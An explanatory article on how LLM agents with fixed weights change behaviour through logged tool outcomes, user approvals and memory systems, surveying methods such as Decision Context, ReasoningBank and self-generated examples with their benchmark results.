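# How LLM agents learn behavioural preferences from logged tool outcomes and user approvals without retraining

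## How can an agent's behaviour change when the model does not?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine the probability it gives each possible continuation, and these usually stay fixed after the model is deployed. An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Coding assistants that search a project, edit its files and run its tests work this way.

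Many agents also keep a log of what they did, whether it worked, and whether the user allowed it. If a program later adds part of that log to the model's input, the agent's choices can change even though the model's weights have not. For example, an agent whose user refused to let it publish code on Monday may propose something else on Friday because the model's input now includes that refusal.

### The agent loop

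*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The program combines the user's request and a set of instructions into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model then outputs either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a program, search, edit a file or use a service. If it outputs a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. The loop ends when the model's output contains no tool call.

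Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It opens the faulty file and the tests, edits the file and runs the tests again. They all pass, so the agent stops calling tools and reports the fix. The model did not change between the first run and the edit, but the text it was continuing now included the failure messages.

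According to Anthropic, when a user or a setting denies a tool call, the model receives a rejection message instead of the tool's output, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

The model keeps nothing between queries. Bolin explains that Codex sends the whole conversation again with every request, so each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. When an agent seems to remember a failed test, its program has sent the failure message again.

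### Weights and context

The context is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far, the results of earlier tool calls. The weights fix a function and the context is the input to it. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, write the agent's action as a random draw:

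a ∼ π_θ(a | I, o, m)

The expression π_θ(a | I, o, m) gives the probability that a model with weights θ takes each possible action a, given its standing instructions I, what the agent currently observes o, and whatever it has retrieved from memory m. In a frozen model θ stays fixed, but the probabilities can still change because a different m may produce a different distribution over actions. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) uses nearly the same formula and attributes the effect of memory to the retrieved text, with no update to θ.

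A frozen model can act differently because it reads different text, which researchers call in-context learning. The word "learning" is slightly loose, because the model doesn't retain what it read once the text is gone. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) gives the example of a security analyst who tells an agent that a service returns its results in pages, so the agent has to loop to collect them all. Corrections like this improve the agent's work while they remain in the conversation, but when the analyst opens a new session the next day, the agent makes the same mistake again.

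The other way to change an agent is to change θ, for instance by fine-tuning on human feedback. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), a classification of what agents do, lists memory updates and parameter updates separately. The Memento-Team's *Memento-Skills* (2026) observes that most agents run on frozen models because repeated weight updates are costly and complicated. When the weights are fixed, any adaptation has to come through the input.

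The weights still affect what an agent picks up from its context, since θ remains in the formula. Vahdat and Vaezipoor point out that an agent's response to a remembered instruction depends on how training prepared the model to treat instructions of that form in that position. One model might follow a line about not publishing code more reliably than another model given the same line.

### From one session to the next

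In-context learning lasts only as long as the text stays in the model's input. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) for a single query, and Bolin warns that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn and use up the window. Codex therefore replaces a long conversation with a shorter version. Anthropic's agents also summarise older history as they near the limit, and the company cautions that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost in the summary. It advises developers to put lasting rules in a project file named CLAUDE.md, which the program includes in every request.

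Carrying experience across sessions more generally requires storing it outside the model. This usually works as a cycle. The agent acts, and a program records what happened, then stores the record either raw or condensed into a lesson or rule. When a new situation comes up, the program retrieves the relevant memories and injects them into the context. (In some systems the agent runs the search itself.) The agent then acts again, which produces a new record. Vahdat and Vaezipoor call the steps between the two actions capture, store, retrieve and inject. *Memento-Skills* describes the same cycle from a different starting point, with the steps observe, read, act, feedback and write.

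Learning preferences from tool outcomes and user approvals follows two earlier lines of work. *Reflexion* (Shinn et al., 2023) had an agent write a reflection on its own failure and read it before trying again. PRELUDE (Gao et al., 2024) instead inferred what a user likes from the edits that user made to an agent's drafts.

Companies have since begun to build the cycle into products. In September 2026 Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reported that Microsoft was adding a "procedural memory" to its agent service to turn records of past runs into procedures for later ones. Microsoft's own evaluations on two benchmarks showed an improvement of about 5 per cent.

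### What one record contains

To support this kind of learning, a record needs six fields: the situation, the action the agent proposed, the user's verdict, the tool outcome, the time and the user. Existing products already log much of this. Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists the data that Cowork, an agent in the company's desktop application, can export to an organisation's own logging system. The export is meant for oversight and cost tracking rather than as a memory for the agent, but its fields closely match these six.

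| Field | An example record | Nearest data in Cowork's export |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | The user has asked the agent to publish a finished repair | The user's prompt (off by default); the project folders |
| Proposed action | Push the code to the main branch of a shared server | Name of the tool; its arguments (off by default) |
| User's verdict | Denied | "Accept" or "reject", and the source of the decision |
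| Tool outcome | None, because the push never ran | Success or failure; error message; duration |
| Time | 3 March, 16:40 | Timestamp; a counter that orders events within a session |
| User | The developer who runs the agent | Account and device identifiers; email address |

By default, Cowork exports neither the prompt nor the tool's arguments unless an administrator switches on the extra detail. The default log could record that someone rejected a shell command at 16:40 but not the command itself, so nobody could learn from it that the main branch was the problem.

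In Cowork's export, an "accept" can come from a person, a configuration setting or a hook, which is code that runs automatically at a set point in the loop. If a setting approves every file edit, the resulting acceptances give little information about what the user thought of any one edit.

### A log of 40 records

Suppose that a coding agent has worked for one developer for a few weeks and has built up this log:

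| Proposed action | Records | Verdict or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Search the project with tool A | 20 | 18 succeeded, 2 failed |
| Search the project with tool B | 2 | Both succeeded |
| Commit code | 15 | The user approved all 15 |
| Push code to a side branch on the shared server | 1 | The user approved it |
| Push code to the main branch on the shared server | 2 | The user denied both |

Committing code saves a set of changes in the project's history, at first only on the developer's own machine. Pushing copies those changes to a server where colleagues can see them. A branch is a separate line of work. Everyone else usually builds from the main branch, so a bad push there can disrupt the whole team, while fixing a bad push to a side branch can normally wait.

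The searches in this example run without asking for the user's permission, so their records have an outcome but no verdict. The two denied pushes never ran, so their records have the user's verdict but no information about whether the pushes would have worked.

An agent with these records in its context might favour tool B, which has a perfect score, over tool A, which has 90 per cent. It might also commit freely and avoid the main branch. But two searches with tool B and two denials from the user are weak evidence, so the agent may not be right to act on them.

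### Three things that "preference" can mean

The phrase "learned the developer's preference" combines things that need separate names, although it is a natural way to describe this agent once it has begun to propose side branches.

The two denials in the log could reflect different wishes. The developer may want a colleague to review everything before it reaches the main branch, or may have objected because a release was due that week and would have allowed the same push ten days later.

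The learned preference is the agent's tendency to choose the side branch over the main branch when it has code to publish, while the log (or a rule drawn from it) is in the context. Anyone can measure this tendency by running the agent many times with the memory and many times without it, and counting how often it chooses the side branch in each case.

Trained tendencies are those the model has before it reads any log. For example, training may incline it to commit in small steps, or to push straight to the main branch unless someone objects. These tendencies are stored in the weights, so they are the same for every user of that model.

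If the developer deletes the log and opens a new session, m in the formula is empty and θ is unchanged. The agent loses its learned preference for side branches and chooses as it would have with no history. Its trained tendencies remain, including any habit of pushing to the main branch, and the developer still wants the same things as before. If the developer instead has a change of mind but keeps the log, the agent retains the learned preference even though the developer no longer shares it.

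Vahdat and Vaezipoor ran an experiment similar to this deletion. They wrote 71 scenarios for a financial analyst agent and a customer support agent. In each, a user corrects the agent's work on one subject, and a later test asks for similar work on another. The model, instructions and tools stay the same, and only the injected text differs. They ran each scenario five times, and a second model, GPT-4, graded the outputs against a checklist. The agent followed the corrections 10% of the time with nothing injected and 95% of the time with the researchers' best memory system. With ordinary in-context learning, where the original conversation stayed in the context and nothing else was injected, it followed them 69% of the time on the 54 scenarios that allowed the comparison.

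Nearly all of the 10% comes from seven scenarios in the categories that test the limits of a correction. The trained behaviour was already right in those scenarios, and an agent with no memory has no correction to misapply. The same team built the scenarios, the checklists and the memory systems, so the 95% probably overstates how well the system works, but the difference between injecting and not injecting is very large.

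In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested an agent on longer tasks while keeping the model's weights fixed. The agent handled 97 simulated banking requests, four times each, and had to find the bank's rules among roughly 700 documents. An attempt succeeded if the bank's database ended up in the correct state. On the first attempt, before the memory held anything from the task at hand, agents with and without memory performed about equally, each solving between 5 and 9 of the 97 requests with Mistral Large. By the fourth attempt, the agent solved 14 if its memory drew only on whether attempts had succeeded or failed, and 23 if it had also received the correct solution after each failure. The agent without memory had not improved.

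The researchers then swapped the models' memories. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% when it read what Claude Sonnet 5 had stored, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% when it read Mistral's store. Since one model can gain the improvement by reading another's notes, the improvement is not stored in either model's weights. However, all three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition only once. The agent also learned something closer to the bank's procedures than to a preference between two actions that would both work.

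A deletion can miss things. An open session still has the old records in its context, and the program keeps sending them until the session ends or a summary drops them. A rule copied from the memory into CLAUDE.md is still included in every request. The 15 commits remain in the project's history, where the agent may read them the next time it checks how things are done.

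## How does a log entry come to affect a later action?

Suppose the developer in the example denies a push to the main branch and types "No, use a side branch instead." That message can affect a push three weeks later only if a program recognises it as a correction, stores it in a usable form, finds it when the agent next has code to push, and puts it where the model will act on it.

Any of these steps can fail while the others work. Vahdat and Vaezipoor tested five versions of their system, Decision Context, on the same scenarios, which makes it a good example for tracing the steps. The simplest version pastes pieces of old logs into the prompt. The full version turns the logs into short rules and delivers each rule at a chosen moment.

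### Capture

Decision Context looks for two kinds of signal in a log: corrections from the user and failures in the agent's own tool calls.

To find corrections, the system classifies each message that follows an action as a correction, an acceptance or a new request. A program first checks for words such as "wrong", "actually" and "instead", and a language model handles the cases that the keyword check can't classify. Some corrections contain no such word, as when a user mentions in passing that amounts should carry the USD symbol. The system then groups all the corrections a user made before accepting the work. If the user changed an instruction twice, the system uses only the final version.

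The developer's typed sentence would pass the keyword check. This method couldn't use a click on a "deny" button with no comment, because there would be no text to check.

For tool calls, a second model (Claude Sonnet 4) reads the record of a finished session. It looks for recurring failures, calls that failed and then succeeded on a retry, and poor sequences of calls. Vahdat and Vaezipoor show it only the tool calls and their results, because when it could read the whole session it wrote rules about everything. Many errors still contain nothing useful to learn. A service may refuse a call because the agent has sent too many requests, or a search may return nothing because there is nothing to find. The model has to separate these from real mistakes without an outside score marking the session as a success or a failure.

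### Store

The simplest version of Decision Context cuts the log at each tool call and saves the pieces as plain text. A correction can then end up in a different piece from the action it corrects, mixed with small talk. A later version saves the log as a graph, in which each step of a session is a node linked to the user, the subject of the work, the evidence the agent used and the neighbouring steps. A program can follow these links from one correction to the later one that replaced it.

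The full version adds a compiling step, in which Claude Sonnet 4 writes a rule from each group of corrections and each pattern from the tool calls. The rule consists mainly of an instruction ("Push finished code to a side branch"), a type (format or content), and a trigger, the situation in which the rule should come up. To choose the trigger, the model finds the point in the recorded session where knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake. For a rule about a tool, this is the step just before the call that went wrong. In the developer's case, it would be when the agent had committed its changes and was about to push them.

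The system also merges duplicate rules, replaces a rule when the same user later changes it, and marks conflicts between different users' rules so it can choose which to follow when they apply.

### Retrieve

Every version searches its memory in two ways and combines the results. One search compares meanings. A small model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The other search, called BM25, scores each text by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. The system ranks the stored items by each search and combines the two ranks:

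score = 1/(60 + r_emb) + 1/(60 + r_BM25)

Here r_emb is an item's rank by meaning and r_BM25 is its rank by shared words. An item ranked first by meaning and fourth by shared words scores 1/61 + 1/64, or about 0.032. One ranked second by meaning but thirtieth by shared words scores about 0.027.

The full version compares the agent's current situation with the triggers instead of the request with the rules. Each node in the graph has two embeddings, one for the step itself and one for everything in the session up to that step. Between tool calls, the system takes the user's request and all the calls and results so far, and looks for triggers with a similar history. This matters for rules that depend on data returned by tools. A rule about companies running out of cash has little in common with a request that only names a company, but it can match once a tool has returned the company's cash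 balance.

### Inject

Before the agent starts, Decision Context injects all the format rules and any other rule whose trigger matches the request. It places them at the start of the conversation as a short invented exchange between the user and the assistant. Between tool calls, the system searches again and adds newly matching rules to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation.

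Vahdat and Vaezipoor deliberately put rules in two places, because a rule's position affects how a model responds to it. Adding a rule late also keeps it out of the middle of a long context, where models often make poor use of material.

### What each version achieved

DC-Bench, the source of the 10% and 95% figures given earlier, gives corrections about one company, Acme, and tests the agent on another, Beta. The agent actually ran in every recorded session, but its tools were mocks that returned outputs fixed in advance, so every version of the memory worked from the same evidence. Each scenario began with an empty memory. A program directly checked some requirements, such as a maximum number of tool calls, and a run that broke one scored zero regardless of the grading model's assessment.

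| Memory | Compliance, all 71 scenarios | Compliance, 10 implicit-learning scenarios | Average tokens injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| Retrieved raw logs | 55% | 10% | 1,705 |
| Logs with annotations | 63% | 20% | 1,063 |
| Graph storage | 70% | 0% | 1,651 |
| Graph plus self-assessment of tool calls | 82% | 78% | 1,641 |
| Full system with compiled rules | 95% | 90% | 159 |

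Graph storage helped most when the agent had to retain a lesson through a long conversation or many other corrections, raising compliance from 21% with raw logs to 82%. When a lesson applied only under certain conditions, compliance rose from 53% to 80%.

The full system injects less than a tenth as much text as the raw-log version, but it first has to write the rules, which takes about 25,000 tokens per scenario. Each later run uses about 6,000 fewer tokens than a run with raw logs, so the full system uses fewer tokens overall after roughly four requests. The main tests used Claude Opus 4.7 as the agent, and on five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI the full system stayed between 93% and 97%.

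Vahdat and Vaezipoor also tested four existing memory methods. Mem0 and Zep, which mainly store facts, reached 12% and 15%. AWM and Memp, which store procedures, reached 34% and 49%. These scores are weak grounds for ranking the methods. Zep injected an average of four tokens per request, so the agent had almost no memory to work with, and the researchers accept that different settings might help both Mem0 and Zep. They also adapted AWM and Memp themselves.

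The versions are cumulative, so it is hard to tell which change caused which improvement. Compliance rose by 13 points between the self-assessment version and the full system, but the full system added compiled rules, triggers, a way to settle conflicts and new injection points all at once. Any one of these could account for most of the rise.

### Lessons that no user stated

The implicit-learning scenarios are the closest to learning from tool outcomes. The agent can learn what it should have done only from the tool calls, for example from a call that failed and then worked after a change, because no user ever tells it.

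The version that retrieved raw logs passed one of the ten scenarios, and the graph version passed none because it captured only explicit corrections. Adding the model that reads tool calls raised the score to 78%. About 11 of the 12 points that this version gained over the graph version across the whole benchmark came from those ten scenarios. The full system passed nine of the ten, and no version passed the remaining one.

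Raw logs failed even in the test mentioned earlier, where the original conversation stayed in the agent's context and nothing had to be retrieved. The agent scored 0% on the implicit-learning scenarios, but above 80% once it also had the full system's rules, which another model had written after reading the record in advance. Without those rules, the agent did not work out the lesson from the conversation while also doing a new task. However, there were only ten scenarios, and the same people designed both the patterns in them and the analyser that looks for such patterns.

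### Rules that do not resemble the request

Similarity search depends on the needed memory having something in common with the request. Memories about content usually do, as when a correction about how to calculate revenue resembles a later question about revenue. But a rule to write "USD" next to amounts has nothing in common with a request for a report on Beta, so a search by meaning or by words may never return it. Similarly, a search of the developer's log could find a denied push when the agent is about to push again, but miss a preference for short commit messages when the request is "fix the login bug".

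Decision Context does not search for such rules. The compiler labels them as format rules, and the system injects them at the start of every task. Most of the benchmark's scenarios leave very little in memory, so a search has few wrong items to return, which partly hides the problem with searching. The raw-log version passed the basic scenarios about tables and answer length but scored zero on the scenarios with 50 and 100 corrections.

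The same weakness affects personal facts. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du et al., 2026) presents 125 tasks in which a user mentions a fact once, such as a nut allergy, and much later makes a request that it should affect, such as asking for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but neither message mentions almonds. GPT-5-mini took the fact into account in 84.0% of the tasks when the researchers put it directly in the context. When six memory systems had to find the fact, the best succeeded in only 14.4%, although all six answered at least 76% of direct questions about the same facts. A larger embedding model barely helped. The researchers had discarded 700 of their first 1,000 candidate tasks because the memory resembled the request, so these figures show how badly similarity search handles such cases, not how often they occur.

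One remedy, which Decision Context uses for format rules, is to keep the memory in the agent's context at all times. In the macaron experiment, this raised the score to 68.8%. However, the memory then takes up space in every task, and if it grows for months, it will eventually be too large to include in full.

Another approach is to select stored exchanges by their estimated usefulness rather than their similarity to the request. *Jetriever* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from an overlapping team, uses a model to estimate whether each stored exchange would help answer the request. The model ranked the right exchange first out of 241 in 84.8% of the tasks, compared with 1.6% for a search by words, and the final answers took the relevant fact into account 76.0% of the time. This cost less than one US cent per request, but the cost rises with the size of the memory because the model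 has to judge every item each time.

### When the agent has the rule and ignores it

Even when an agent finds the right memory, it may not act on it. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 invented work histories in which a user states a rule once, in passing. In one, the user remarks while discussing an outage that every public-facing endpoint (an address where outside programs can send requests) must limit how often anyone can call it. Weeks later, the user asks for a new password-reset endpoint and doesn't mention the limit. The researchers' own simple memory system, BRIDGE, retrieved the relevant part of the history in all 20 cases, but the model applied the rule in only 7. In 12 of the 13 failures, the user's exact words were in the model's context.

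They then added a step in which a model read the retrieved notes, picked out any standing instructions and put them in a labelled block at the top of the context. In a fresh run, this raised the success rate from 52.6% to 94.7%. A general summary, which needed the same extra model call, lowered it to 40.0%, so the extra call alone does not explain the improvement. The unchanged system's success rate varied between runs, from 35% to 52.6%, but the improvement is much larger than that difference.

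*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a smaller case. An agent kept timing out in four tests where it had no file access, because its instructions began with an order to read a file. An automatic optimiser added an exception below the order, which stopped the timeouts in two tests. Placing the exception above the order and making it explicitly override the order stopped them in all four. Both this change and the labelled block altered a rule's wording as well as its position, so neither experiment separates the effects of the two. Even so, automatically adding each new rule to the end of a list is probably a mistake.

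*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo et al., 2026) measured the same problem with real corrections. It used 19 tasks with 29 checks, drawn from about two months of one user's work with coding agents and covering requirements such as cleaning up files and following a set workflow. Six models satisfied an average of 31.6% of the checks with no memory, 42.5% with Mem0 and 55.0% with the user's full list of rules in the context. Reducing the list to the relevant rules did not help (54.0%). Compliance reached 70.1% when the system attached a scope and a test to each rule and ran the tests while the agent was still working.

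Besides injecting rules as text, the system checks the agent's work and can block an action or send the work back. In a second experiment, with simulated users, Zhou and colleagues compared the full system with the same selected rules given only as text. On one benchmark, the share of responses that broke a preference was 15 or 16 percentage points lower with the full system for each of three models. On another, where the text alone already worked well, the difference was less than three points. For a preference that a program can test, such as never pushing to the main branch, such a check is likely to be more dependable than any wording.

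### Rules or raw records?

Vahdat and Vaezipoor conclude that agents follow short commands more reliably than descriptions of past corrections. They suspect that training has made models especially sensitive to words like "must", but they have not tested this.

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether four existing agent systems depend on their memories by damaging those memories and checking whether the agents' behaviour changed. Performance fell on most tasks when they emptied the raw records of past successes or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. It hardly changed when they did the same to the condensed lessons, even when they replaced the text with meaningless symbols. In one system that stores only lessons, removing them lowered success on four sets of web tasks, but irrelevant lessons worked about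 as well as the right ones.

The results are compatible if a lesson's effect depends on what kind of lesson it is. Many of the lessons that Zhao and colleagues examined were vague, and the models could often answer factual questions well without any memory. The rules in Decision Context are narrow commands, and the agent usually failed DC-Bench scenarios without them, so memory could improve its results more. A rule like "be careful when publishing code" would probably have as little effect as the lessons in the damaged memories.

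Some knowledge also loses its value when a program condenses it. Liu and colleagues compared BRIDGE, which keeps summaries of whole sessions along with the original text, with LangMem, which stores separate facts. LangMem did better on rules that the user had stated (80% against 35%). BRIDGE did better on procedures that the user had only demonstrated, for example by taking the same steps in four past incidents (88% against 55%). The figures are imprecise because each test had only 20 scenarios, but the differences are large and held in three other fields of work. For the developer's agent, this suggests storing the denied push as a rule, and keeping some of the 15 approved commits as examples if the agent should copy the developer's commit style.

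When Vahdat and Vaezipoor attached a one-sentence reason to every rule in DC-Bench, every model they tested scored the same as with the bare rules or slightly worse. They attribute this to models evaluating whether the reason is good enough and sometimes overriding the rule. DC-Bench measures compliance, so it counts an override as a failure, but a developer might want the override if the rule was written for a release that has since gone out.

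### Choosing when to remind the agent

Zhao and colleagues estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced the model's output and found that the record of the current task had far more influence than the stored lessons. They recommend inserting experience when the agent needs it instead of always placing it at the start.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, built a similar system at Meta that works within one long task, not across sessions. Over many steps, an agent may notice a requirement and later break it while fixing something else, or repeat a command that has already failed. The information may still be in its context, but it no longer affects the next action.

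One solution is to run a second model, the memory agent, alongside the working agent. After every step, the memory agent reads the task description, the last eight messages and its own memory bank. One section of the bank, which the working agent never sees, tracks progress and open problems. The bank also contains stable facts, such as file paths and requirements, and a list of what the working agent tried and what happened. The memory agent updates the bank, then either sends the working agent a short reminder for its next step or sends nothing.

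In one test, an airline customer claimed Gold status and asked for compensation, but the airline's database listed the customer as an ordinary member. The agent without memory paid the compensation. When a memory agent was added, the agent handling the request received a reminder to rely on the verified record.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the working agent and Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, success on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 37.6% to 45.9%. That is seven more tasks out of 85. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, it rose from 55.0% to 61.8% of 278 tasks. Wu and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. (The full system's overall score is slightly lower in this comparison than in their main results.)

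| What the working agent receives | Airline (50 tasks) | All 278 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.0% | 55.0% |
| A reminder or silence | 78.0% | 61.2% |
| A reminder at every step | 72.0% | 61.5% |
| The whole memory bank at every step | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| Reminders from a model with no memory bank | 62.0% | 60.8% |
| Memories found by Mem0's search | 68.0% | 60.8% |

Wu and colleagues prefer an average that gives the three businesses equal weight. On that measure, the full system scores 64.3%, compared with 63.5% for a reminder at every step. The evidence for withholding some reminders is still weak, because constant reminders did just as well over all 278 tasks, and the full system's advantage on the airline tasks is three tasks out of 50.

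The memory bank also added little to the overall score, since a model without one did almost as well. Part of the improvement may come from a stronger model commenting on a weaker one's work. When Opus 4.6 did both jobs, the gains shrank to 2.4 points on Terminal-Bench and 2.5 on τ²-Bench.

The quality of the reminders also depends on the model that writes them. Wu and colleagues tried a much smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, as the memory agent, but without training, it made the working agent slightly worse. Training it, while leaving the working agent's weights unchanged, raised success on Terminal-Bench from 37.6% to 41.1%, or three tasks. Even with Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, most of the remaining errors came from poorly chosen reminders, such as those that presented a guess as fact or repeated information the working agent already had.

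## What can an agent learn from its successes and failures?

A program can turn logged outcomes into memory in three ways. It can show the agent past runs as examples, have a model write lessons from those runs, or count how often each action succeeded. A run is everything the agent did on one task, from the request to the final answer. All three methods require someone or something to decide what succeeded, and "success" can mean several things.

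### Three meanings of success

In the narrowest sense, a tool call succeeds if it returns without an error. The 18 successful searches with tool A in the developer's log are successes of this kind. The tool ran each time, but it may not have found the right file.

A task succeeds if the agent achieves what the user asked for. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that had to find the date of a customer's first purchase on a shopping site. It looked only at a table of recent orders and reported the date of the latest one. The agent could open and read the table, so a log of tool calls would show nothing wrong, but the answer was incorrect.

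A completed task can still leave the user dissatisfied. If the agent fixes a login bug by rewriting half the project, the developer may reject the change even if every test passes.

An error message belongs to a single call, so it is fairly clear which action went wrong. A failed task may contain 30 calls, and the final result doesn't show which one caused the failure. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Most experiments on learning from outcomes still measure completed tasks, because a benchmark can check them automatically. These experiments provide little evidence about whether users would be happier with the agent.

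### Examples, lessons and counts

Suppose the agent describes a bug to tool A in a full sentence and gets no results. It then searches for the exact error message and finds the faulty file. An example saved from this run would show both searches. A lesson might read "Search for the exact error message, not a description of the problem." A count would record two successful calls, because an empty result is not an error.

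| Method | Which tool | Which arguments | What order | How to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past run as an example | The tool that worked that time | The exact search text | The full sequence of steps | The repair, if the run includes one |
| Written lesson | A choice and when to make it | A general pattern | The steps that matter | The mistake and its remedy |
| Success count | How often each tool worked | Only with separate counts for each kind of argument | Nothing | Only with a separate count of retries |

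The first two methods have been in use for several years. *Reflexion* used its written lessons only for further attempts at the same task. *ExpeL* (2024) drew general insights from runs on training tasks, then retrieved both the insights and the successful runs when working on new tasks. *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), listed as AWM in the earlier comparison, found routines common to successful runs and stored them as workflows.

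### Reusing successful runs

In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) tested how much an agent can improve by using its own completed runs as examples. Their agent started with 4 to 18 human-written examples and attempted training tasks. Whenever it completed one, a program added the whole run to a database, including the agent's plan and its reasoning at each step.

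On a new task, the agent first writes a plan. At each step, it writes its reasoning about what it sees and then chooses an action. Before each choice, the program uses the goal, the plan and the latest reasoning to retrieve the six or ten most similar examples, so the examples can change as the task goes on.

Sarukkai and colleagues discarded failed runs because of the credit assignment problem. An agent can imitate a successful run from start to finish, but it can use a failed run only if it knows which parts were good.

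Successful runs also vary in quality, since an agent can complete a task despite making a bad decision. The researchers tried two ways of selecting better material. One was to run five agents in parallel, each with its own database. After 10 tasks, and each time that total doubled, the program replaced the worst-performing database with a copy of the best.

The other method scores each stored run by how often it helped:

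Q(τ) = Σ o_i f_i(τ) / Σ f_i(τ)

The sums cover every task i for which the program retrieved run τ. Here f_i(τ) is the number of times it retrieved the run during task i, and o_i is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it failed. A run retrieved six times during a completed task and twice during a failed one scores 6/8, or 0.75. For each training task, the program keeps only the successful run with the highest score.

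The tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In ALFWorld, the agent moves around a simulated house and handles objects by typing commands. In InterCode-SQL, it answers questions by querying databases, and in Wordcraft it combines elements to make new ones. The success rates are averages over five repetitions.

| Examples in the database | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
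| Human-written only | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| All successful runs added | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| Selection of whole databases | 91% | 78% | 64% |
| Selection of runs by Q | 90% | 81% | 72% |
| Both selections | 93% | 82% | 69% |

Storing successful runs produced most of the improvement on ALFWorld. Selecting runs by how often they helped added only one point there, but eight on Wordcraft. The agent needed both selection methods to reach 93% on ALFWorld.

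A run could have a high Q without helping if the program mostly retrieved it for easy tasks. Choosing among runs of the same training task reduces this problem, because those runs tend to be retrieved in similar situations. Q still seems to measure something useful. Sarukkai and colleagues also built databases from the lowest-scoring runs, and these performed worse than databases of the highest-scoring runs at every size on ALFWorld and Wordcraft, but only at smaller sizes on InterCode-SQL.

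The ALFWorld figures in the table come from 3,500 training tasks. After only 100 tasks, the agent with both selections scored 81%, slightly below the 84% it reached by keeping every success. Early on, the program has few attempts from which to estimate which databases are best, so it can discard good material by accident. One developer's log is likely to be closer to 100 tasks than to 3,500, so keeping every success may be the better choice.

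The larger GPT-4o reached 88% on ALFWorld with the human-written examples alone, so storing successes helped the smaller model about as much as switching to GPT-4o would have. Newer models would start from a higher score and have less room to improve.

Examples can also use many tokens. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent handles email, payments and shopping through simulated apps. Showing the agent one run from the most similar solved task raised its success rate by 29 points, compared with 13 points for a fixed, hand-written run. But each additional run added about 100,000 tokens per task, because the program includes the full example in the prompt at every step.

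Showing the agent short snippets of old runs takes fewer resources. After each step, the program uses the agent's latest reasoning to find similar moments in those runs. It adds those few steps to the end of the prompt for one decision, then removes them. Gupta and colleagues found that snippets also improved performance, with almost no extra resources, and that combining them with whole runs worked best.

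To build the collection of solved tasks, the agent retried each training task until the benchmark's checker confirmed a correct solution. This succeeded on over 95% of the tasks, but ordinary work rarely comes with such a checker.

### Learning from failures as well

ReasoningBank works without a checker and also uses failed runs. When the agent finishes a task, a model reads the request and the run, then labels the run a success or a failure. In response to a second prompt, the model explains why a successful run worked, or why a failed run went wrong and how to prevent the failure. It writes up to three memory items per run, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. The model is instructed to write general strategies and not to mention specific websites.

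For a new task, the program finds the stored task with the most similar request and adds its items to the agent's standing instructions. At each step, the agent must state whether it will use each item. In the first-purchase example, a stored hint led the agent to the full order history, where it found the right date.

Ouyang and colleagues tested this on WebArena, a set of 684 tasks on simulated websites, and on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real software issues. The memory started empty and grew as the agent worked through the tasks one by one.

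| Benchmark and model | No memory | Raw successful runs | Workflows (AWM) | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 35.4% | Not tested | 38.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 53.4% | Not tested | 57.4% |

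The agent also needed fewer steps, with most of the reduction on tasks it completed. Buying a pair of men's shoes took 10 steps with memory instead of 29, because the agent had stored advice to filter by category first. ReasoningBank used only about 4% more tokens per task than the agent without memory, including the tokens used to judge runs and write lessons.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how much the failures contributed by comparing memories with and without them on WebArena's 187 shopping tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent without memory completed 39.0% of the tasks.

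| What the memory stores | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Raw runs | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| Workflows (AWM) | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Lessons (ReasoningBank) | 46.5% | 49.7% |

Adding failures to AWM made it worse. A workflow is a routine to copy, so one drawn from a failed run may lead the agent to repeat the failure. ReasoningBank instead prompts a model to identify what to avoid after a failure, but most of its improvement still came from successes. Adding failures raised its score by 3.2 points, or about six of 187 tasks, a gain small enough that luck could explain part of it.

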